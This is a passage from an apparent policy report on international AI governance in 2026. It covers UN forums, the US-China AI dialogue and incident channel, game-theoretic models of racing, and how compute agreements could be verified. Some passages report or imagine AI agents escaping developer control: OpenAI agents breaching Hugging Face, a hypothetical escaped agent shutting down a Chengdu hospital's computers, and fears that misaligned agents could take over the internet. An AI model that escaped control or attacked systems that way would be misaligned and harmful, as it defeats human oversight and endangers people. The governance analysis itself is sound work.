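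*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, attributes the difficulty to the universal membership that also makes the Dialogue legitimate. The co-chairs of the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priorities, a more ambitious aim than a summary but still well short of a rule.

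The second session is also the last the General Assembly has authorised. The panel's members serve until early 2029, so unless governments extend the Dialogue, they will have no dedicated meeting to discuss the panel's 2028 report. They could extend it in 2027, when they review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which they first promised both bodies. An extension would require little of governments, and it would help show whether those that praised the Geneva session meant it.

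### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, which neither the Dialogue nor the summits can do. But any of its five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, can block a decision. Even a joint statement on AI and international security, which Slovenia organised in December 2025, won support from only three of the other 14 members (France, Denmark and Greece), according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

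France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and called a ministerial meeting on AI for the 23rd. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. In an essay the next month, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot wrote that France acted because the summer's incidents happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised better security. He added that it would be naive to think governments knew of every incident. Australia's prime minister disclosed his country's case on the day of the meeting.

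Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face all asked for more international cooperation, but governments were divided. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the companies' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global structures. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI, but said each country should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua.

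The meeting was a briefing, where the Council hears speakers and does not have to decide anything. But France raised loss of control in the body responsible for international peace, and other members can now raise it again. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the UN was not driving the global discussion on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

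### Four positions

The American position has barely changed since September 2025. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records Kratsios telling the Council that month that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies. A year later he said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had taken the same line at the General Assembly the day before, using "superintelligence", now his administration's term for AI in general.

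The United States also has a positive programme for AI. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, argued in June that governments should view AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He presented a declaration to that effect, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also objected that many international efforts promote burdensome regulation and are open to growing Chinese influence.

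There is a serious case against a global rule, because countries that build no frontier models would hold most of the votes while the burden would fall mainly on the few that do. The rule might also lock in testing methods while testers still disagree about how to measure a model. But the United States also wants to influence the rules other countries adopt. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes an export policy meant to spread American technology together with American standards and governance models. A country that buys the technology gets rules it had no vote on, and the June withdrawal of two Anthropic models showed how quickly Washington can change them.

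China favours the UN as the venue for AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. At the September meeting its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

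If AI affects everyone, the United Nations, to which nearly every state belongs, has a better claim to set rules than a group of allies or a few companies. That argument appeals to many governments that have no particular liking for China. What China would accept in practice is less clear. It could block any measure it disliked in a process that requires consensus among governments, and none of these statements commits it to letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

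European governments want shared rules and cite the summer's incidents as a reason. Voluntary promises did not prevent those incidents, the companies now say they cannot manage the risk alone, and a country that regulates by itself may lose business to one that does not. Barrot wants AI development to keep pace with people's ability to understand and control it, and compared the task to regulating atomic energy. Miliband promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards. The G20 may be a more practical route than a UN treaty because it includes both the United States and China, but it also decides by consensus. The EU has weakened Europe's case by recently postponing most of its own rules for high-risk AI.

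European governments also disagree with Russia about who should take part. Switzerland, speaking for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, told the Geneva session that AI governance must involve civil society and companies as well as states and be firmly based on human rights. Russia told the Security Council that the dialogue should be between governments. Governments meeting alone would have less reason to discuss how some of them use AI to watch their own citizens, one of the threats the Swiss speaker named.

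Developing countries ask for both access to AI and a say in its governance. In an interview before the Geneva session, Tammsaar said that two countries have nearly all the leading developers, and that developing countries fear AI is advancing so fast that those left behind may never catch up (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). In Bridgetown, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told the Geneva session that existing commitments need financing and measurable progress (South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)).

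The demand for money is partly a safety argument, since a global standard does little for a health ministry that has no one to test AI systems. It is separate from the demand for influence, because shared chips would not give the ministry any say over a developer in California, and a vote at the United Nations would not give it testers. Rich governments can therefore meet one demand and ignore the other, and access to their own companies' products is easier to grant than influence.

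### 128 speeches and a divided vote

In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI. Four years earlier, five delegations had raised it. The rise shows that AI has become a subject leaders feel they must address, but the count includes passing remarks as well as detailed proposals, and it combines different concerns. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, for example, spoke about machines that might soon decide what happens on the battlefield in Ukraine, a subject the Dialogue is not allowed to discuss.

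Two months later, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Russia proposed the draft, which supports the scientific panel and the Dialogue, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported. It also affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, according to EconoTimes. Abstentions do not count under the Assembly's rules, so the draft passed comfortably, but its 79 supporters make up only 41% of the UN's members. The full Assembly makes the final decision.

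The vote is an unreliable guide to which states support the Dialogue. The EU objected to the draft even though its diplomats had called the Geneva session a milestone. According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as a victory for states that want a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations. Some of the 57 opponents probably objected to the sponsor or the wording rather than to the Dialogue, and some supporters may have cared mainly about its promise of wider access to technology. A vote on a similar text from Kenya or Brazil might have gone quite differently.

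Guterres asked for far more that same week. In Bridgetown he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Governments cannot agree on a text about their existing forum, so they are unlikely to agree on independent oversight within a year unless a serious accident changes their minds.

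### Signatures and conduct

Governments' signatures and votes are a poor guide to what they do. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, yet its AI Security Institute supports the International AI Safety Report and coordinates the institutes' testing network. The United States voted against the UN panel, but two Americans sit on it, and an American government centre tests models before release. China did not sign in Seoul. The Chinese company Zhipu accepted the commitments for developers there but then published no safety framework.

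Some of the most valuable cooperation leaves no public record. No declaration mentions Britain's classified briefing on the cryptographic weaknesses, and the United States reached a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents in the same season that it warned the Council against global governance. Someone who looked only at American speeches and votes would have expected neither.

Public texts are most informative when they contain a specific promise and a date. The Seoul ministers had until the Paris summit to develop shared thresholds, so anyone could see that they missed the deadline. The New Delhi declaration set no comparable test. Guterres's request has a date, but no government has promised to meet it.

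## The talks between the United States and China, and the groupings each has formed

An agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most frontier development. Their officials have discussed AI risks on and off since 2024. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but there was no clear public evidence that the channel worked or that the dialogue had taken place as planned.

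### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first government talks on AI between the two countries took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called them "constructive", according to Xu and Yang (2024) in China Daily, but no second round followed. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests that part of the problem was who attended, and calls for each government to send senior officials together with technical experts. Both are needed because engineers cannot make commitments for a government and few diplomats can explain why a safeguard failed.

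The change of administration in Washington then ended the talks. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue them recalls that the team showed little interest.

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached one agreement before Biden left office, affirming in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only that final decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would still make the decision, but mostly on the basis of the system's output. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead.

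Interest in talks revived in 2026. In February, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments, and American officials explored an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. After the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing on AI.

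| Meeting | Result on AI | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First talks between officials | Each side's comments |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to start a dialogue | Chinese foreign ministry briefing |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Separate written statements by both governments |
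| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails"; humans involved in major military decisions | American television interviews |

### What the two governments put in writing

The September agreement is the best documented. Each government published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
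| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two versions agree on the essentials. Both mention a "next" exchange because officials had already discussed AI, alongside trade, in New York that month. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called those exchanges candid and constructive. The exchanges covered early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

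The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement still uses "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter because a Chinese duty officer who took the American term literally might think the channel was only for machines more intelligent than people.

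Neither version gives the dialogue decision-making power or limits what developers may build. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a written framework before the summit. A fuller document may therefore exist, but the public statements contain none of its details.

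The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could help in a crisis involving military AI, but it is separate from the incident channel.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

American officials gave different impressions of the preparations. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described talks "at a technical level" and had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). Both may have been right, since Bessent was describing what he hoped the talks would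 produce and Rubio what they had produced so far.

Public sources do not confirm that the dialogue met in November. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. Officials could have met in the last week of the month without announcing it, or they could regard the talks around the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange.

Trump and Xi themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that sought to suppress the technology. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported.

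Bessent gave the most specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement

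The three wordings set different rules. If a general approved an air campaign in the morning and software picked every target for the rest of the day, that would satisfy the third version but break the first. It is unclear whether Xi would accept any of them, because all three come from an American official's television interview. The agreement goes further than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its content is much less certain.

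Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. Rubio expected AI to come up too, but neither government has publicly promised a particular result on it. A published date for the dialogue and a named office on each side would be a modest but useful outcome.

### What an incident channel needs

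An incident channel is meant to stop a government from taking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and starts shutting down computers at a hospital in Chengdu. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to servers in Virginia. Tsinghua CISS warns that, amid the current mistrust, each government could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. A call from Washington within the hour might prevent retaliation and help the hospital stop the agent.

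Both governments would first need contacts who answer at any hour, with interpreters and technical staff nearby. In mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Outsiders also could not tell who was responsible for the dialogue. When a reporter asked in October when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson told him to ask the department in charge, the Beijing Daily reported.

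The American contact would also have to know about the escape. Federal law does not generally require developers to report such incidents, and OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face showed how long it can take to trace an attack to the company responsible. So the channel could fail in the Chengdu case even if both governments wanted it to work.

Next comes a threshold for calling. Three possible rules give very different results:

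| Event | Call if people are badly hurt | Call if a model escapes its developer's control | Call if the other side might suspect an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, an American company | No | Yes | Probably not |
| An escaped American agent shuts down the Chengdu hospital's computers | Only if patients are harmed | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals elsewhere use a Chinese open-weight model against an American bank | No | No | Possibly |
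| A model discovers a weakness in common encryption | No | No | No |

Waiting for injuries would often mean calling too late. Reporting every escape would produce more calls, many about events that never affected the other country, but both sides would also learn more about how models fail. The last rule is best suited to preventing conflict, but someone would have to guess what the other government will think. The two sides could combine it with a rule requiring a call after any confirmed escape into the other country's systems.

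None of these rules would trigger a call about the weaknesses that AI found in encryption. Warning China about them might help protect its hospitals and banks, but it would also reveal which American systems were vulnerable. A channel for accidents is probably the wrong place to settle that problem.

An agreed message format would save time and reduce mistranslation. In the Chengdu case, the first message might state when the agent escaped, whether it was still running, which internet addresses it used, how to block it and whether any government had ordered its actions. The cause could wait for a later message. Both sides would also need shared definitions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a Chinese state media account, lists the definitions of "major risk" and "severe loss of control" as questions for the November talks. It also calls for rules on which events to report,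 how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a side fails to report.

The caller also needs some protection for its secrets. The hospital needs only enough information to shut the agent out, not the model's parameters or a description of how the agent broke in elsewhere. The two governments could promise to use a message only to respond to the incident, not as grounds for sanctions. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, and companies might still worry that their warning could end up with a competitor. The receiving government must also decide whether to believe that an attack was accidental, which is partly a problem of verification.

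No public evidence shows that the channel has carried even a test call. The governments could be testing it in secret, and they have good reasons not to publish a telephone number. But they could announce that the line exists, name the offices responsible and report how often they test it, without revealing anything sensitive.

### Narrow talks or binding limits

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, without negotiation. It would deal with cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Tsinghua CISS similarly proposes starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists. Neither government gains when a small group uses AI to make a pathogen, so officials can discuss the danger without first settling who should lead in AI.

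Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such forums last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A similar dispute could halt an AI forum, perhaps when the two sides needed it most.

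Others want rules for developers. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would apply earlier than an incident channel, which is used only after a model has escaped. Yuyuan Tantian has demanded consequences for a side that fails to report an incident, which also goes beyond an informal exchange. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials have worried about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. A shared minimum standard for testing could reassure both governments.

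A reason to expect little from the talks is that both leaders want to win the AI race. Shortly before the September agreement, employees at leading American AI companies had called for slower development. Trump and Xi both rejected such calls, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Bessent says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes a few months' lead could decide a conflict has a strong reason to avoid any limit that slows it down.

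The record so far supports narrow talks more than the alternatives. The two governments moved from no dialogue to an agreed incident channel in a few months, while Trump rejected strong regulation on the same day he endorsed minimum guardrails. But the talks should go beyond technical exchange. If officials spend three years comparing tests while developers can ignore the results, the talks may improve understanding without making anyone much safer. A limited promise, such as completing certain security checks before an agent test that could reach the internet, would be a reasonable next step because it would not slow either side much.

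### Trading chip controls for safety

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips to protect its lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened these controls, including on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy with a licence.

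The journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks Washington should consider loosening chip export controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. The United States has little else to offer that China wants as much. In the same article, the consultant Paul Triolo warns that publicly portraying China's progress as dependent on "illicit extraction" and loopholes will make technical talks harder.

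One objection to trading chips for safety promises is that China could break its promises the day after delivery and keep using the chips for years. Faster Chinese development could also increase the risks that the pact was supposed to reduce. Bessent reported that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build its own supply, so Beijing is unlikely to give up much for more of them. More advanced chips would be a better incentive but would give away more of the American lead.

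Rented computing power might suit a bargain better than exported chips, because the operator of a data centre outside China can cut off a customer. The United States could permit access for three months at a time and renew it only if the Chinese developer met agreed testing conditions. Checking what the developer did with the computing power would still be a problem, and China might refuse to let its companies depend on a permission that Washington could withdraw. That worry would be understandable after the sudden withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June.

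MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal to keep export controls out of the talks is more practical in the short term. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new restrictions, which is some evidence that such restrictions need not stop the talks. They may still have reduced what China was willing to offer, but nobody outside the meeting knows whether they did.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica

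The United States and China have also each formed a grouping of countries. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. Its purpose covers both cooperation on AI and global AI governance. The US-led Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by June 2026, concentrates on supply chains.

The legal form of each grouping affects what it can ask of its members. China's is an intergovernmental organisation, which normally needs a permanent staff and a budget, so its members will have to decide who pays. As founder and host, China has the strongest reason to contribute, but a large Chinese share could make other members doubt the organisation's independence. Pax Silica rests on a non-binding declaration that cannot oblige signatories to pay, so money for a new chip factory or mine has to come from governments or investors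 that choose to fund it.

The Shanghai organisation's broad purpose includes safety, but a mandate to discuss governance does not create a duty to test models or report incidents. Pax Silica mainly concerns security of supply. A trusted source of chips can make it harder for an enemy to interfere with the hardware, but a model trained on those chips could still give a made-up drug dose or help a hacker. Neither grouping therefore replaces the network of testing institutes.

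China presents American partnerships as divisive. Asked in November about an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to drawing ideological lines and forming "closed and exclusive" circles, according to China News Service. The ministry has also been careful about the role of China's own organisation. When a foreign reporter suggested in September that the new incident channel reflected America's narrow approach more than China's broader one, spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should remain the main channel for global governance, according to Sputnik.

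The two groupings have not split the whole world between them. Even with no overlap, their two texts would have at most 53 signatories, so at least 140 of the UN's 193 members have signed neither. The groupings also have different tasks, so a country could buy minerals through one and discuss governance in the other. The United States and China, which founded them, still talk to each other directly.

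The claim is more convincing for technology. If one group of countries builds on American chips and models while another relies on Chinese ones, each may adopt its supplier's tests and security rules. A hospital that later wanted to switch suppliers might have to repeat its safety checks, and an incident report written for one system might be hard to use in the other. Governments' investments could gradually make this split more likely, though signing two documents has not by itself caused it.

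Many ordinary safety problems fall outside both groupings. Indonesia, for example, signed the agreement in Shanghai, but if an Indonesian bank discovered that an American AI agent was leaking its customers' data, the Shanghai organisation would have no authority over the American developer. Pax Silica deals with the supply chain, and the US-China incident channel would not help either, because Indonesia is not a party to it.

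## Why cooperation falls short, and what other regimes suggest

Trump says that he and Xi both favour guardrails for AI, yet neither has accepted a limit on what his own country may build. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two explanations for such a standoff, and each calls for a different remedy.

### Two games

Suppose two states, A and B, can each race or hold back, where holding back means releasing no frontier model until it passes agreed safety checks. The tables below list A's payoff first and B's second, and the numbers are illustrative.

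In the prisoner's dilemma, racing pays more whatever the other side does:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| A races | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 9 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 3 each, although they would prefer the 6 each would get if both held back. Talks alone do not help, because each state would break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own. For both to hold back, the payoffs have to change, through penalties for racing or rewards for restraint.

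In the assurance game, a state that races alone gets only 4, perhaps because its leaders think a rushed model could escape their own control:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does, and races only out of fear that B will race. If q is the chance that B holds back, A expects a payoff of 6q from holding back and 4q + 3(1 − q) from racing, so it should hold back when q is above 60%. Reassurance can be enough here because neither state wants to cheat a partner that cooperates. Site visits, shared test results and a staffed hotline all raise q.

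Which game the United States and China are playing depends on what their leaders believe. An official who thinks a few months' lead could decide a war sees the prisoner's dilemma. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet. For someone who shares that fear, winning the race looks much less attractive, and the situation is closer to the assurance game. Scientific assessments can therefore change the game if both governments believe them.

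The payoffs may also be unequal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten it with "throttling". In the tables, this threat would lower China's payoff from racing. But it could also convince Beijing that Washington wants to win rather than cooperate, which would make reassurance harder.

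Real states decide whether to cooperate many times, and the fear of losing future cooperation can keep two states cooperating even in a prisoner's dilemma. That fear restrains them less if one of them thinks that gaining the lead once would decide the contest permanently.

### When keeping a promise pays

A state that has signed an agreement may still be tempted to break it. Let g be its gain from a breach that nobody detects, L its loss from a breach that somebody does, and p the chance of detection. If keeping the agreement counts as zero, a breach is worth on average

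(1 − p)g − pL.

The state complies when this is negative, which means when

p > g / (g + L).

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a secret breach raises a state's payoff from 6 to 9, so g = 3. If detection ends the deal and brings sanctions that leave the cheat with nothing, L = 6 and the chance of detection must exceed one third. Other cases need much better inspection:

| Consequence or belief | g | L | Chance of detection needed |
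|---|---|---|---|
| The deal ends and sanctions follow | 3 | 6 | Above 33% |
| The deal ends and both sides race | 3 | 3 | Above 50% |
| Sanctions follow, but a lead seems decisive | 12 | 6 | Above 67% |
| Only bad publicity follows | 3 | 1 | Above 75% |
| Nothing follows | 3 | 0 | Even certainty is not enough |

The last row fits many summit promises, such as the Seoul ministers' missed deadline for shared risk thresholds.

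Repeated inspections can make detection likely enough even if each one will probably miss a breach. If each visit has a 10% chance of exposing it, four independent visits have a 34% chance, just above the 33% required in the first case. False alarms weaken the incentive to comply because they punish states that do. If an honest state has a 10% chance of being wrongly accused and suffering the same loss as a state caught cheating, the required chance of detection rises to 40%.

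The formula leaves out timing. If inspectors discover a secret training run after it ends, the state may face penalties but will still have the model. The formula also treats the state as a single actor, whereas a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge.

### What inspectors could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements to control AI hardware. An inspectorate would have to track new chips, monitor the chips it knows about and find any that a state has hidden.

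New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at a few factories could count chips as they leave and follow them to a data centre.

At a declared data centre, inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared workloads to see whether the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) defines a workload as a computer program, such as one that trains a model. If doubts remained, inspectors could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient.

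*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is less optimistic. It finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. The two assessments are compatible because inspectors can already switch a data centre off, but cannot yet confirm that one running normally does only permitted work without exposing its secrets. Few governments would sign an agreement if shutting down data centres were its only dependable tool.

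*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect evidence of what a declared cluster of chips is doing, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. Somebody must still judge whether the activity was allowed, and the method does not detect undeclared chips.

Hidden sites are the hardest problem. The difficulty depends on their size, which Koopmanschap and Barten measure in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

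| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Little, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

In one analysis of satellite images, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the operators of these data centres were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could conceal the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave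 roughly a million unaccounted for.

Even the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, one with 10,000 H100s, could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days and California's threshold of 10^26 in about 290 days. This assumes each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

Most proposals focus on large training runs because nobody can yet define a dangerous system well enough to ban it directly. Scher and Thiergart give this reason in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and suggest excluding computers too small for such runs, partly to avoid burdening their owners. Focusing on large runs works only while dangerous models need a lot of computing power. If a capability needs 100,000 chips today and better algorithms cut that number by two thirds each year, it will need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three,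 too few for satellites to detect reliably.

Progress in algorithms is much harder to inspect than hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification mechanisms, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. These depend on access to people and code, and a government that accepts cameras in a data centre may still refuse to let foreigners question its scientists.

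Copies of a model's weights (its trained parameters) may be even harder to detect. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checks the owner's computers finds nothing missing.

The chance of detection is therefore high for a large new data centre, uncertain for a concealed one and very low for a stolen copy of a model. An agreement is most likely to work if it limits things that are hard to hide, even if they are not the most dangerous.

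### How four other regimes work

| Regime | What it inspects | Who pays | What happens on breach | Where the likeness to AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nuclear material and declared sites, with wider access in states that accept an additional protocol | Member states, through assessed and voluntary contributions | Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council | Nobody can copy plutonium |
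| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well each state oversees aviation safety | Member states | It publishes serious concerns, and other states may restrict flights | A country can turn away an aircraft more easily than a download |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Weapons stocks, their destruction and chemical plants | Member states; owners of chemical weapons also pay for checks on their destruction | It can suspend a state's rights and refer grave cases to the UN | Inspectors can identify a chemical in a sample, but not every dangerous capability in a model |
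| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Members' financial rules and practice, through peer review | The Bank for International Settlements | Mostly peer pressure | National supervisors already have legal powers over banks |

Nuclear inspections are designed around the amount of material needed to make a bomb. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one, and aims to detect the diversion of that amount within a month if the plutonium is in a form that can quickly be made into a weapon. An AI inspectorate would have no such fixed quantity, because the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling. Kerry and colleagues add that nuclear energy was never a broad general-purpose technology. Limits on AI chips could delay a hospital's new diagnostic system, whereas limits on plutonium have very little effect on hospitals.

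The comparison has a political weakness too. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI inspectorate would have to focus on the United States and China, which are the equivalent powers in AI, and either could veto any penalty in the Security Council. Detecting a violation may not stop even a weaker state if the penalty is insufficient. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, and the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

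In aviation, countries can penalize poor safety oversight by restricting access to their markets. In June 2015 ICAO published a serious concern about Thailand's oversight of its airlines. That December the United States barred Thai airlines from starting new services to American airports. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, after Thailand had recertified its international airlines. An AI regime could similarly let countries refuse models from a state with poor oversight. This would work for companies that need foreign customers, but not for open-weight models that people can download anonymously.

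The chemical weapons treaty is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because its inspectors enter ordinary private factories. Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but there is no public record of a state doing so. To protect trade secrets, the treaty lets the inspected state cover sensitive equipment and log off computer systems during these inspections. AI inspectors could not allow this, because they would need to examine the computers.

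The Financial Stability Board (FSB) shows how much governments can do without a treaty. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate standards that national regulators then apply. Each year it names about 30 banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and regulators make them hold extra capital. It has also begun to consider AI, and its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers that one weakness could spread quickly because so many institutions depend on the same few models and cloud providers, according to Bogantes Zamora and Finlay. But the FSB's standards work because bank supervisors can enforce them in their own countries, and federal regulators in the United States have no comparable power over AI developers.

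### What three experts asked of the Security Council

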